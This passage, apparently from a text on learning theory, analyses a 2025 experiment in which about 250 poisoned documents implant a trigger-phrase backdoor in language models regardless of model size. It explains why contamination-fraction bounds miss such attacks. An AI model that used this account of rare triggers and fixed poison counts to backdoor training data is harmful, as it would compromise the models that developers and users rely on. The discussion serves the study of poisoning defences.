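Average error can also hide harm that an attacker triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a fixed number of poisoned documents. The documents created a backdoor, so the models produced gibberish after a certain phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

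At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016% without weakening the attack. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in smaller experiments with a different backdoor and in experiments that poisoned a later stage of training.

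A bound in terms of the contamination fraction would suggest the opposite. If the attacker controls a fixed number of documents, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the training set grows, and so does every floor of order $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^2$. At 0.00016%, the floor of $2\varepsilon$ for nasty noise in classification would be about three errors per million inputs. The theorem and the experiment are compatible because the theorem weights each error by how often the input occurs. If the phrase appears in one ordinary input in a billion, a model that always fails on it has an average error only one billionth higher, even though an attacker can use the phrase every time.

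Adding clean text also dilutes the attack less than the poisoned fraction suggests. A phrase chosen to be rare hardly ever occurs in clean documents, so nearly all the documents that contain it are poisoned, whether the rest of the training set has a billion words or a trillion. In Kearns and Li's construction, the adversary had to match the number of clean examples at one heavy input. Here there are almost none to match, and the attacker needs only as many documents as the training method takes to learn the association. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of training steps that include poisoned text, but leave this for further study.

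The loss could be the error on the worst input instead of the average error. Without further assumptions, the minimax risk would be as large as the loss allows, even with no poisoning, because clean data give no information about inputs that never occur in them. A useful bound needs an assumption that relates rare inputs to common ones, as smoothness did for regression functions when the loss was the largest error at any point. No one has established a comparable assumption for language models.

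The experiments show that standard training is vulnerable, but they don't establish a lower bound either, because they don't rule out a way of learning from the same text that isn't vulnerable. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the only backdoor on which Souly and colleagues tested it.
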